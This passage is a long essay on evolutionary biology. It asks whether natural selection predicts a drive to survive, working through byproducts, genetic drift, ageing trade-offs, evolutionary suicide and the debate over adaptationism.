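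The timing of changes in the jaw gives the byproduct explanation some independent support. In *Oblique human symphyseal angle is associated with an evolutionary rate-shift*, Pampush and others found that the front of the jaw began to change rapidly between *Australopithecus anamensis* and *Australopithecus afarensis*, early human relatives who lived millions of years before anyone had a modern chin. Selection for chins can hardly explain that. But there is more than one candidate for the trait that produced the chin as a byproduct. In *Short Faces, Big Tongues*, Coquerelle, Prados-Frutos and colleagues (2013) suggest that the human face shortened while the tongue did not, and that the chin is a side effect of rearranging the mouth so that people could still breathe and swallow.

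Whether something is an adaptation also depends partly on how biologists divide the organism into traits, a point *Consciousness at sea* quotes from the philosophers James DiFrisco and Grant Ramsey. Treated as a single knob of bone, the chin is either an adaptation or a byproduct, but if it is treated as nine distances, some are adaptations and others are byproducts. "The drive to survive" may be a similar case, since it could refer to fear, hunger, the avoidance of pain and much else, and these need not share an evolutionary history.

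### A byproduct that follows from mathematics

The chin's history is uncertain because nobody can rerun human evolution. Physicists studying the immune system, however, have found a byproduct that they derived from first principles and also watched appear in simulated evolution.

T cells are white blood cells that inspect protein fragments on the surfaces of other cells. These fragments act as ligands, which are molecules that bind to a cell's receptors. Fragments of the body's own proteins typically detach from the T cell's receptor within about a tenth of a second, whereas foreign fragments may stay bound for ten seconds. A T cell should respond even to fewer than ten foreign ligands, but it should ignore any number of ligands that bind for three seconds or less. In *Phenotypic spandrel*, François, Hemery and colleagues (2015) use the term absolute discrimination for this sorting of ligands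 by quality (here, binding time) regardless of quantity.

Experiments show that ligands just too weak to trigger a response in a T cell can stop it from responding to stronger ones. François and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, any cell capable of absolute discrimination would have this property, called antagonism. It therefore need not have evolved to stop the immune system from attacking the body.

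Suppose the cell responds when some internal signal T rises above a threshold Θ. If quantity makes no difference, any number of ligands of exactly the critical quality must give T = Θ. Start with L₁ of these, then add L₂ more. The signal stays at Θ. Now lower the quality of the added ligands by a small amount d. The signal must fall, because it depends on quality, and to a first approximation it becomes

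T = Θ − L₂ × d × 𝒜

where 𝒜 is a positive number that measures how sensitive the signal is to the quality of a single ligand. The signal is now below the threshold. Adding weak ligands has reduced it, although in a simpler system, where every bound ligand adds to the signal, they would have raised it.

In the simplest network that François and colleagues analyse, the signal equals the average quality of all the ligands present. If the threshold for a response is 4, a thousand ligands of quality 5 give a signal of 5, and the cell responds. Adding three thousand ligands of quality 3 lowers the average to 3.5, so the response stops, even though the thousand ligands of quality 5 are still there.

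In *Principles of Adaptive Sorting Revealed by In Silico Evolution* (2013), Lalanne and François used a computer to evolve simulated networks of chemical reactions by adding and removing enzymes. They scored each network by how much its output revealed about whether a ligand bound for 3 seconds or 10, across 30 concentrations from 1 to 10,000. They presented one kind of ligand at a time, so a network's response to mixtures could not affect its score. According to *The case for absolute ligand discrimination* (2015), the procedure quickly converges on a simple design in which bound ligands switch off an enzyme that the output needs, which cancels out the effect of ligand quantity.

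Antagonism also appeared, because all the ligands in a mixture act on the same enzyme. It was so severe that, by Lalanne and François's figures, a network exposed to 100,000 of the body's own ligands would need far more than 10,000 foreign ones to work properly, whereas a real T cell can respond to fewer than ten.

The researchers then reran the simulation with the body's own ligands present, so that any loss of sensitivity these ligands caused now lowered a network's score. In the networks that evolved, a ligand had to stay bound through at least one further chemical step before it could affect the enzyme. The body's own ligands rarely stay bound that long, so they caused little loss of sensitivity. Selection had weakened the byproduct where it did the most harm, but ligands just below the threshold still interfere, as the derivation requires.

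The result has exceptions. The derivation assumes that the signal varies smoothly, so a cell that registered only the longest binding time among its ligands would not show antagonism. A cell that enormously amplified differences in binding time would also avoid it, as in a published model with 25 successive steps. François and colleagues also admit that, without evidence about the evolutionary history of living T cells, it is hard to be sure that their antagonism is a byproduct. There is no such doubt about the first simulation, because the researchers chose what to select for.

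Antagonism also shows that evidence against an adaptive explanation is not necessarily evidence against the trait. Someone who predicted antagonism in T cells because it protects the body from its own immune system would have been right that it exists, but possibly for the wrong reason. A survival drive might likewise accompany some other ability that selection favoured. Predicting the drive on those grounds would require an argument, like the one for antagonism, that the drive comes with the ability.

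### Chance

A trait can also spread without selection acting on any trait. Each generation inherits a sample of the previous generation's genes, so gene frequencies can change by chance. A population of N individuals who each carry two copies of a gene has 2N copies in all. If the differences between these copies don't affect fitness, each copy is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later ones. A new neutral mutation therefore has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation.

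The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out in 1962 how selection alters that chance. If each copy of a new mutation changes fitness by s, the probability of fixation is approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

for an idealised population in which all individuals have the same opportunity to breed. Real populations usually behave like much smaller ones, and biologists therefore replace N with an "effective" population size. The table gives the results for a mutation that raises or lowers fitness by a tenth of one per cent.

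| Population size | Neutral, 1/(2N) | Helpful, s = 0.001 | Harmful, s = −0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100 | 0.50% | 0.61% | 0.41% |
| N = 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.20% | 0.0037% |

In a population of 100, selection barely matters. The helpful mutation is only about 1.2 times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one, and the harmful mutation is two-thirds as likely as the helpful one. In a population of 1,000, the helpful mutation is about four times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one, and the harmful mutation is less than a tenth as likely as a neutral one. Even then, the population loses the helpful mutation 99.8% of the time. The effect of selection depends on 4Ns, where N is the population size and s is the mutation's selective advantage or disadvantage. When the absolute value of 4Ns is well below 1, a mutation behaves almost as if it were neutral.

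In 1968 Kimura proposed that most of the differences in DNA and proteins that accumulate between species are neutral or nearly so. Suppose neutral mutations arise at a rate μ per gene copy per generation. A population of N diploid individuals then produces 2Nμ of them each generation, and each has a 1/(2N) chance of becoming fixed. Multiplying the two gives μ, so neutral changes should accumulate at that rate regardless of population size. The theory also explains why the least important parts of proteins tend to change fastest, since mutations there do the least harm.

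Biologists still dispute how far the neutral theory holds, and the answer varies between species. Nick Smith and Adam Eyre-Walker estimated in 2002 that selection had driven about 45% of the protein changes between two species of fruit fly. Estimates for humans are generally much lower, as expected given the smaller human population.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini emphasize such findings. In their reply to critics in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, they quote the biologist Eugene Koonin, who wrote that selection "is not quantitatively dominant" in the evolution of genomes. He may well be right, but counting DNA changes gives the same weight to a change with no effect as to one that alters behaviour. Kimura himself accepted that selection was the main force shaping the form and behaviour of organisms.

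### The drift barrier

Drift also limits how good an adaptation can get. The geneticist Michael Lynch argues that selection improves a trait only until the next improvement is too small to overcome chance, a limit he calls the drift barrier. Human genetic diversity suggests an effective population of around 10,000 over much of our history. Setting 4Ns equal to 1 gives an s of 1/40,000, so selection could do little to spread an improvement that raised fitness by less than that.

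Lynch's main evidence comes from errors in copying DNA. Most mutations that matter are harmful, so selection should generally favour more accurate copying. Humans make roughly one error per 100 million DNA letters per generation, while many bacteria make fewer than one per billion. Lynch argues that selection has been able to refine the copying machinery further in bacteria because their populations are enormous. This counts against the idea that whatever would help an organism must have evolved, although a drive that often saves an animal's life would raise its fitness by far more than one part in 40,000.

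The barrier may also help explain why the human genome contains so much DNA. An extra stretch that does nothing does its carrier very little harm, and in a small population selection may be too weak to remove it. In 2012 ENCODE, a large collaboration to catalogue the genome's working parts, announced that it had assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if the stretch took part in some detectable activity, such as binding a protein or being copied into RNA, in at least one type of cell.

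In *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013), Dan Graur and colleagues objected that activity of this kind does not establish a function. They too used the heart as an example. It pumps blood, but it also makes sounds and adds about 300 grams to a person's weight, and nobody thinks those effects are its function. Chris Rands and colleagues (2014) instead looked for DNA in which selection has been removing mutations, and estimated that it makes up about 8.2% of the human genome. Their method could miss DNA whose function is recent or depends on its length rather than its sequence. Even so, the 8% and 80% figures differ mostly because they count different things. The larger figure includes all DNA that has an effect, while the smaller one estimates how much DNA selection has preserved for its effects, which is much closer to selection for.

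### What would mark a drive as an adaptation

Adaptationists can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that drift and side effects explain drives. They argue that chance may fix a single mutation but will rarely assemble a complicated mechanism, and that selection tends to eliminate anything that uses many resources and brings no benefit. According to Kimura's formula, a mutation with an advantage of 0.001 in a population of 1,000 is about four times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one. If a mechanism needs ten such mutations, and each has this advantage when it arises, all ten are more than a million times as likely to become fixed as ten neutral ones.

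The argument is strong against drift but weaker against byproducts. The multiplication applies only if the parts evolved separately, and a byproduct can be as intricate as whatever produces it. Reading, for example, takes elaborate processing in the brain, but writing is only a little over 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so selection can hardly have built the brain for it. A trait's cost is not decisive either, since trait B spread despite selection against it because it was tied to something more valuable.

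Evidence that a drive is an adaptation would therefore have to come from the drive itself. The most direct evidence would come from making some animals more fearful, for example, without changing their other traits, and then counting their descendants. It would also help to find a brain mechanism that serves the drive and little else, which researchers could disable without impairing the abilities that the drive might be a byproduct of.

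Comparing species can supply some of the history. William Cooper and colleagues (2014) compared 66 lizard species and found that island species, which generally face fewer predators, let a person come closer before fleeing than mainland species did. If wariness were an unavoidable side effect of a lizard's brain, it should not vary with danger in this way. Island lizards might have had fewer frightening experiences, but raising island and mainland lizards under the same conditions would show whether the difference is inherited.

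Such evidence would show selection for fleeing from predators. It would not be enough to establish a drive to survive, since the two would nearly always have led to the same behaviour in the lizards' ancestors. To tell them apart, a biologist would have to see how the lizards respond to dangers their ancestors never met. Hedgehogs, for example, roll into a ball when threatened, which works against most predators, but many also do it in front of cars.

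## Why a trait that selection favours may not serve survival

Suppose a biologist has ruled out side effects and chance, and has good evidence that selection favoured a disposition for what it does. The disposition may still do nothing to keep the animal alive, because selection depends on how many descendants an animal leaves. *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* quotes Lewontin's example of a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays without making it any better at using food.

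In a hypothetical pond with food for 1,000 adults, each adult lays ten eggs and dies. One egg in ten grows up, so each adult just replaces itself (ignoring sex). A mutant that lays twenty eggs leaves two adult offspring instead of one, and its descendants take over the pond. But the pond still has food for only 1,000 adults, so now one egg in twenty grows up and each adult again leaves one adult offspring. No adult lives longer than before, and an egg is half as likely to survive. The population may even shrink, Lewontin adds, if a predator switches to eating the young because they have become so common, but selection would still favour laying more eggs.

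### Ageing

Lewontin's mutation merely fails to help adults survive, but selection can also favour genes that kill their carriers. *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence* (Williams, 1957) used this possibility to explain ageing. Williams thought it remarkable that an animal can develop from a single cell but cannot do the simpler task of maintaining its body. In 1891 August Weismann had suggested that selection produced a death mechanism to remove worn-out individuals. Williams objected that few wild animals live long enough to die of such a mechanism and that decades of research had failed to find one. It was also hard to see how selection could have produced it, because an animal that lives longer leaves more offspring, other things being equal, so selection should normally lengthen life.

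Williams therefore assumed that ageing is harmful and looked for a benefit that outweighs the harm. His hypothetical example is a gene that helps bones to harden in a growing animal but later hardens its arteries too. Biologists now call this antagonistic pleiotropy, meaning that one gene helps at one age and harms at another. Williams gave the fitness of such a gene as

W = (1 + m₁p₁)(1 + m₂p₂) …

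where each m is the size of an effect, positive or negative, and each p is the share of an individual's expected reproduction that the effect touches. Late effects have a low p even in a species that does not age, because accidents, predators and disease will already have killed most individuals.

Suppose that 60% of animals survive each year, whatever their age, and that survivors produce an average of two-thirds of an offspring on each birthday. A newborn then leaves an average of one offspring over its lifetime, so the population replaces itself. Now an allele appears that raises breeding by 20% at ages one and two, but kills its carriers at age six, just before they would have bred.

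| Age | Chance of reaching it | Expected offspring without the allele | Expected offspring with the allele |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.400 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.240 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 6 and over | 5% (age 6) | 0.078 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.000 | 1.050 |

Carriers leave 5% more offspring, so the allele spreads. (Williams's formula, which multiplies the two effects, gives 4%.) The allele kills every carrier that reaches age six, but only one newborn in twenty would live that long without it. In Sober's terms, there is selection for early breeding and selection of early death. Selection also favours other genes that delay the damage, but it weakens as the damage moves to ages that few animals reach.

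Peter Medawar had proposed a simpler explanation, in which mutations that do harm late in life and no good earlier accumulate because selection is too weak to remove them. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by checking whether long-lived animals are at a disadvantage when young. Austad and Hoffman (2018), in *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?*, report that researchers have usually found such a disadvantage when they looked seriously for one. Certain mutations in the gene *daf-2* double the lifespan of a small roundworm but reduce its reproduction by 18–23%, mostly early in life. When researchers put these mutants in competition with ordinary worms, the mutants died out within four generations, or three if food came only at intervals. Mutations in another gene, *age-1*, lengthen life by 65% and cause no detectable disadvantage while food is plentiful, but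 mutants competing with ordinary worms soon die out when food is scarce.

An experiment on fruit flies also supports this reasoning. Stephen Stearns and colleagues killed flies at random, at a high rate in some populations and a low rate in others. After 60 generations, flies from the high-mortality populations matured earlier and lived shorter lives. Austad and Hoffman warn that laboratory conditions are unnaturally stable, but opossums show a similar difference between a mainland with predators and an island without them.

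The evidence in humans is less direct because nobody can run breeding experiments on people. In *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases*, Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues (2025) link an early first period and early childbirth to faster ageing, and interpret this link as antagonistic pleiotropy.

### Breeding at the cost of life

Some animals breed once and then die, and simple arithmetic shows when selection will favour this. Take a species that can breed at one year old. A female who breeds every year lays B eggs, of which a fraction c survive to breed, and she herself survives to the next season with probability s. She therefore contributes cB + s breeders to the following year. A female who puts everything into one season lays B′ eggs, dies, and contributes cB′. Breeding once does better if

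B′ − B > s/c

If one egg in a thousand survives, and a female who laid fewer eggs would have a 20% chance of breeding again, then s/c is 200. A female who lays more than 200 extra eggs will therefore leave more descendants, even if the effort kills her. Pacific salmon lay thousands of eggs and die soon afterwards, but the formula fits them only roughly because they take several years to mature.

In the mites and midges that Gould and Lewontin mention, the young feed on their mother's body, and a few days later their own young feed on them. The fungus these animals eat will soon run out, so a female gains much more by reproducing quickly than by outliving her young.

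The male antechinus, a mouse-sized Australian marsupial, mates for two or three weeks and then dies. Stress hormones give him energy by breaking down his tissues, but they also destroy his immune system. Females usually survive to rear their young, and some breed again the next year.

Sexual ornaments involve a milder version of this trade-off. Male guppies in Trinidad have bright spots that attract females but also the fish that eat guppies. Males are duller in streams where dangerous predators are common, so predation evidently limits the ornament without eliminating it. If a display reduced a male's chance of surviving to mate by a fifth and doubled the number of his mates, it would multiply his expected offspring by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

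### When success depends on what others do

In these cases, the trait shortens animals' lives but at least gives them more offspring. Selection can also leave every animal in a population with both a shorter life and fewer offspring, because whether a trait benefits one individual may depend on what the others are doing.

*Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection* (Bourrat, 2020) describes the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of how selection can favour a trait that does not serve survival. Animals meet in pairs over a resource worth V offspring. Two Doves share it. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, which retreats unhurt. Two Hawks fight, and each gets (V − C)/2 on average, where C is the harm from fighting, also measured in offspring.

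Let V be 2 and C be 4. In a population of Doves, every animal gains 1. A lone Hawk gains 2, so Hawks spread. As they become common, they meet each other more often and lose 1 each time, until Hawks make up half the population. At that point a Hawk gains half of 2 minus half of 1, and a Dove gains half of 1, so both gain 0.5. Selection has halved the average animal's gain, yet no individual could do better by switching. Forest trees are in a similar position. A tall trunk takes a lot of resources to grow, and a tree needs one largely because its neighbours have them.

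### Evolving to extinction

In some models, natural selection drives a healthy population to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) describes such models after quoting Darwin's claim that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". *Evolutionary suicide* (2005), a review of these models, presents the process as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinctions, that the environment changed and the species failed to keep up.

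One of Parvinen and Dieckmann's models has consumers that feed on a living resource, such as predators on prey. The resource has a weakness, in that it cannot replace itself once it becomes too sparse. If N is the density of the resource, a consumer that harvests with intensity s has a growth rate of

r = esN − m

where e is the efficiency with which it turns food into offspring and m is its death rate. The growth rate always rises with s, so a consumer that harvests harder than its neighbours will outbreed them. But a population that neither grows nor shrinks must have r = 0 on average, and therefore an average resource density of m/(es). Each more intensive type drives the resource down to a level at which the previous type starves. Eventually the numbers of consumers and prey begin to swing up and down, and when s passes a certain value the resource falls too low to recover. Both populations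 die out, and no consumer could have avoided this by harvesting less, because greedier ones would have replaced it.

Evolutionary suicide can also involve two species. Many plants trade sugars for minerals with fungi on their roots. In part of the model in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, each partner gains by taking a resource it already has plenty of, because the loss makes the other less able to take the resource that the first partner needs. The damage escalates until both are extinct. In other parts of the model, the partnership is stable.

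These are models, and Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) note in *Putting theory to the test* that direct evidence is rare. They produced some with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that digests protein by releasing enzymes into its surroundings. Mutants that make no enzymes save resources and live off what the others digest. They grew the bacteria on gelatin in a stirred vessel, with fresh medium flowing in and about 12% of the culture flowing out every hour, so the cells had to keep dividing to avoid being washed away. Populations of only enzyme producers stayed dense for the eight days of the experiment, but those that also contained mutants collapsed.

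Stirring matters because it prevents producers from keeping their enzymes among themselves. Lynn and colleagues list several ways wild microbes avoid collapse, including poisoning the cheaters. So the experiment shows that selection can destroy a population, but such extinction may well be uncommon in nature.

### Whether selection maximises anything

Despite such cases, many ecologists predict behaviour by assuming that selection maximises fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that theory justifies the assumption. The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution in 1932 as a population climbing a hill, where height stands for average fitness. For one gene with two alleles, the picture follows from his formula

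Δp = [p(1 − p) / 2w̄] × dw̄/dp

where p is the frequency of one allele, Δp is its change in a generation and w̄ is average fitness. Everything in the square brackets is positive, so p moves in whichever direction raises w̄. But the formula holds only if animals mate at random, selection acts only on survival, and the fitness of each genotype is fixed. In 1964 Patrick Moran constructed a model with just two genes in which average fitness falls. The trouble, as Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, is that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, and an allele that helped a parent may do harm in the combination that a child inherits.

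R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930) covers only part of the change in average fitness, the part that would occur if each allele's average effect on fitness stayed the same. George Price pointed this out in 1972. Until then the theorem had puzzled biologists, because it seemed to show that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness and, since a variance can't be negative, should never fall.

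The Hawk–Dove game shows the difference. Suppose each animal has five offspring plus whatever it gains in contests, and a tenth of the population are Hawks. Hawks then average 6.7 offspring, Doves 5.9, and the whole population 5.98. After one generation, Hawks have risen to 11.2%. If Hawks and Doves still had 6.7 and 5.9 offspring, the average would have risen by 0.0096. This equals the variance in fitness divided by the average, which is the theorem's result for separate generations. But animals now meet Hawks more often, so both types have fewer offspring and the average falls by 0.005.

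The theorem is true on Price's reading, but Birch denies that it then shows that selection tends to raise fitness, because selection may also cause the part of the change in fitness that this reading leaves out. In the example, selection produced the extra Hawks. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. Birch replies that where fitness depends on gene frequencies, selection changes the environment in this sense just by acting, so the environment is never constant.

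Alan Grafen has tried to establish a different claim, that organisms end up behaving as if each were choosing the option that maximises its own fitness. This is more plausible, since it holds for individuals in the Hawk–Dove game even though average fitness fell. But it also has exceptions. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects people against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. Selection keeps the allele common where malaria is common, and some children of two carriers inherit the disease. Peter Hammerstein compares such situations to streetcar stops, where a population stays until a suitable mutation appears. Whether one appears before the environment changes is an empirical question, and Birch concludes that biologists should look for maximisation under particular conditions and check that those conditions held when a given trait evolved.

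Grafen worries that if the link between selection and good design is too weak, Darwin was wrong. Bourrat tries to restore the link by considering many local populations over long periods. Across all of them a trait meets every mixture of rivals, so its average success hardly depends on the mixture in any one place. Selection should then raise average fitness overall. That may explain why complex organs are so common, but it does little to help predict what animals in one particular population will do. Okasha, in *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, also warns against likening selection to goal-directed choice. None of these writers claims that selection maximises survival. Even if Grafen is entirely right, organisms appear to maximise their own or their relatives' reproduction, and the long-lived worms did badly by that standard.

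### Dispositions without the goal of fitness

Animals act through mechanisms that respond to particular cues. Selection left them these mechanisms by acting on their ancestors, and it cannot adjust what they do now. They do not pursue reproduction as a goal and adjust everything else to it. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that people make this error because the feedback in natural selection resembles the way a person pursues a goal, and they then attribute evolution's supposed goal to the organism.

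In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. Their example is a woman salting her eggs. It is better to ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how it worked when salt was hard to get, than to ask how the salt increases her fitness, which is pointless. Where animals do have goals, they expect these to be immediate ones such as staying warm or protecting an infant. They add that probably no computational system could have maximising fitness as a goal. That seems too strong, since a person can decide to have as many children as possible, though very few do.

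*Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) also argues that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about past environments. Behaviour remains useful only to the extent that the present resembles those environments. An essay on Read the Sequences applies this to the human taste for sugar and fat. That taste suited people who often came close to starving, but people now live among cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

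A disposition that protected an animal's ancestors can kill it. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. If there are street lamps behind the beach, many crawl inland and die. An animal that sought survival itself, and understood its situation, would turn around, but the hatchlings are following a response to light that evolved when it led their ancestors to the sea.

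Changes in the environment can also make survival less likely to lead to reproduction. With contraception, people can satisfy their sexual desires without having children, and many people who take good care of their health have none. Selection favoured both the desire for sex and the fear of danger because they increased reproduction, but both now operate even when they don't lead to children.

### What remains of the prediction

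An adaptationist can fairly reply that nearly all of these animals had to survive a long time before they could breed. A salmon that dies after spawning has spent years avoiding predators. In Williams's formula, p is 1 for anything that affects survival before the first breeding season, so a gene that makes young animals careless puts all of their reproduction at risk. Austad and Hoffman add that organisms must also survive after breeding if they are to breed again.

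In the worked example, an allele that raised breeding by 20% at ages one and two could spread even if it killed its carriers at age six. If it killed them at five, the gain and the loss would almost cancel out. If it killed them at three, they would leave 23% fewer offspring, and selection would remove the allele. Selection therefore strongly favours staying alive in animals with much of their breeding still ahead of them, unless they can gain a great deal by taking a risk.

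A biologist who knows little about a species can therefore predict fairly confidently that wild animals that have yet to breed, or that breed repeatedly, will usually have dispositions that protect them from the dangers that commonly killed their ancestors. Sacrifice for close relatives is an exception that depends on selection among genes. Predicting how much risk an animal will take for a mate, how long its caution will last or how it will respond to a new danger requires knowing when it breeds, what usually kills it, what its rivals do and where its ancestors lived.

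The drive to acquire resources has the same limits. Young mayflies feed for months or years in streams and ponds, but the winged adults have no working mouthparts and live for a few days at most. Pacific salmon stop eating around the time they enter the river to spawn. A prediction that these animals would seek food would be correct for most of their lives but wrong for the stage at which they breed.

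## How biologists test claims of adaptation, and the case for adaptationism

Williams, himself a leading advocate of explanation by natural selection, complained about careless adaptive explanations before Gould and Lewontin did. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation* (1966), he wrote that biologists had no sound and generally accepted procedure for answering the question "What is its function?" and relied largely on taste and intuition. He and other adaptationists wanted better tests of adaptive explanations. Some of the tests biologists have since run are far more rigorous than the bluebird studies.

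### Three kinds of adaptationism

People who argue about adaptationism often mean different things by it. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three positions:

1. Empirical adaptationism is a claim about nature. Selection is powerful and present nearly everywhere, few constraints limit the variation it works on, and biologists can largely predict the results of evolution from selection alone.
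2. Explanatory adaptationism is a claim about what matters. The apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology, and selection solves it.
3. Methodological adaptationism is advice to researchers. They should approach an organism by looking for adaptation and good design.

A biologist can hold one kind of adaptationism without the others. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Dawkins accepts the explanatory kind but not the empirical kind. Dawkins can grant that most changes in DNA are neutral, because neutral changes would not explain eyes anyway. Williams thought selection was very powerful but called adaptation an "onerous" concept that biologists should invoke only when necessary. He may therefore have accepted empirical adaptationism while rejecting the methodological kind.

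Gould and Lewontin attacked empirical and methodological adaptationism. They also wanted to weaken the link between the two, which is that looking for adaptation first makes sense if most traits are adaptations. Their paper did little to challenge explanatory adaptationism, because they offered no rival explanation of eyes or wings.

Inferring a survival drive from natural selection requires empirical adaptationism. Explanatory adaptationism implies that selection produced the eye, but it leaves open whether an unstudied trait is more like the eye or more like the redness of blood, which is a by-product. Godfrey-Smith complains that Dawkins and Dennett sometimes slide from the explanatory claim to the empirical one, as when Dennett warns biologists not to underestimate the ingenuity of "Mother Nature's creations".

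### Mayr's defence

The biologist Ernst Mayr replied to Gould and Lewontin in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983). He agreed that an organism is an integrated whole and that looking for a separate adaptation in every tiny part would be absurd, but he denied that most evolutionists did this or that they expected perfection. Darwin had written that selection makes an organism only as perfect as its competitors, or slightly more so.

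Mayr's main argument for starting with selection is that it is easier to support with evidence than chance is. Almost any feature might have arisen by chance, but a biologist can probably never prove that it did, while it is often possible to show that selection would favour the feature. Mayr concludes that researchers should try adaptive explanations first, and tentatively attribute to chance whatever these fail to explain. He sees nothing wrong with replacing one failed adaptive explanation with another. Nobody objected when researchers studying how birds navigate considered the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn.

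The comparison with navigation is only partly fair. Birds do navigate, so they must have some mechanism for it, but a feature may have no function. Showing that selection would favour a feature also does not show that it did. Chance is easier to test as an explanation than Mayr thought, as von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues showed with ape skulls.

Mayr also claims that every advance in physiology for centuries has been based on asking what an organ is for. William Harvey asked why veins have valves, and the question helped him discover that blood circulates. Mayr adds that without such questions biologists would probably still not know what the thymus does. The thymus also shows the danger of giving up the search for a function too early. In 1961 Jacques Miller found that mice whose thymus had been removed at birth could not mount normal immune responses, yet two years later Peter Medawar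 still suggested that the white blood cells in the thymus were an evolutionary accident.

Godfrey-Smith notes that many readers will object to "every". Miller was studying leukaemia when he made his discovery, so he did not start from the adaptationist's question. Harvey published in 1628, long before anyone had thought of natural selection, and he discovered what the valves do now. Mayr's examples strongly support asking what a part does, but give less support to assuming that selection made it for that purpose.

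Mayr says that all of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives to adaptation ultimately depend on selection, but genetic drift does not. Novick (2026), in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, grants that selection plays some part in the other alternatives, but thinks Mayr's reply makes sense only to someone who already regards adaptation as the main question.

### Optimality models

Many adaptationists work with optimality models. A biologist lists the things an animal could do, estimates how each would affect its fitness, and calculates which is best. Geoffrey Parker did this for yellow dung flies, whose males wait at fresh cow dung and mate with females that arrive to lay eggs. The longer a male mates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for another female. Parker used the measured returns and search times to calculate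 that the best duration was about 41 minutes, while the flies' actual average was about 36.

Critics ask what such a result tests. John Maynard Smith answered in 1978 that the method does not require nature to optimise. He and Parker argued in 1990 that optimality models test biologists' understanding of the constraints on an animal, and are not meant to show that selection produces optimal solutions. On this view, Parker's model tested his assumptions about what the flies can do and what they give up to do it. The flies mated for five minutes less than the model predicted, which suggested that he had left something out. Parker and Leigh Simmons later included body size and found that large males, which transfer sperm faster, should mate for less time than small ones, as they do.

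Adaptationists' best reply to the charge that they ignore constraints is that calculating an optimum can help reveal them. Without that calculation, nobody would have noticed that the observed time was five minutes short. Godfrey-Smith mentions a version of this argument in which constraints are so hard to detect directly that departures from an optimum are the best clue to them.

A biologist can blame every mismatch on a faulty assumption and never doubt that the animal is optimal. *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time* (Pierce and Ollason, 1987) argues that biologists should not expect animals to be optimal in the first place. Maynard Smith conceded that optimality methods could not be useful if organisms were not well adapted to survive and reproduce. He also said that biologists generally apply the methods to traits for which neutrality is implausible.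 That is sensible, but it means we can learn little about other traits from successes with these.

In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, Potochnik distinguishes a strong use of optimality models, which claims that selection is the only important influence on the outcome, from a weak use, which represents only selection's influence. Potochnik thinks biologists seldom intend the strong use. The weak use withstands most of the criticism, but it supports weaker predictions because other influences may push the trait away from the optimum.

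Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman offered a different defense of adaptationism in 1993. They asked why a trait persists in competition with its alternatives, whatever its origin, and defined an adaptation as the variant with the highest fitness among a specified set in a given environment. Their test, as Novick describes it, is to imagine a mutant without the trait competing with animals that have it. If the mutant would do worse, selection is enough to explain why the trait persists. If the mutant would do better, some constraint must have prevented it from arising.

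Biologists can often carry out a version of this test, though claims about the distant past are harder to test. The result depends on which alternatives they include. The soft seams in a young mammal's skull would count as an adaptation for birth under this definition, although they are older than mammals. A biologist predicting a trait that nobody has observed must first know what variants could arise, because there is no known trait to compare with alternatives.

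### Dennett on reverse engineering

Dennett regards adaptationist reasoning as unavoidable, because biologists are doing reverse engineering. An engineer who takes apart a competitor's product assumes that its parts are there for reasons, and tries to work out those reasons. One of Dennett's examples is the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Scholars inferred that it modelled the motions of the heavens because its gear ratios would have made it good at that.

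The example is persuasive, but somebody certainly made the mechanism for a purpose. Biologists disagree about what purpose a given part of an organism serves, or whether it has one. Reverse engineers also have to recognise features that serve no purpose, such as the seam left by a mould, which they do by knowing how the object was made. Biologists need to know how organisms develop for the same reason.

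In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett goes further and claims that adaptationist thinking is "not optional", and that medicine and the life sciences would collapse without it. Godfrey-Smith replies that claims of this kind have a terrible record. In 1790, less than seventy years before Darwin published the *Origin of Species*, Kant declared it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass by natural laws that nobody had designed.

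### Hamilton's sex ratio

Adaptationists can make numerical predictions about the sex ratio that data could clearly refute. Fisher's model predicts equal numbers of sons and daughters when both require the same resources to rear, but it assumes that males compete for mates with males from the whole population. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton analysed the case where males compete mostly with their brothers and near neighbours, which he called local mate competition.

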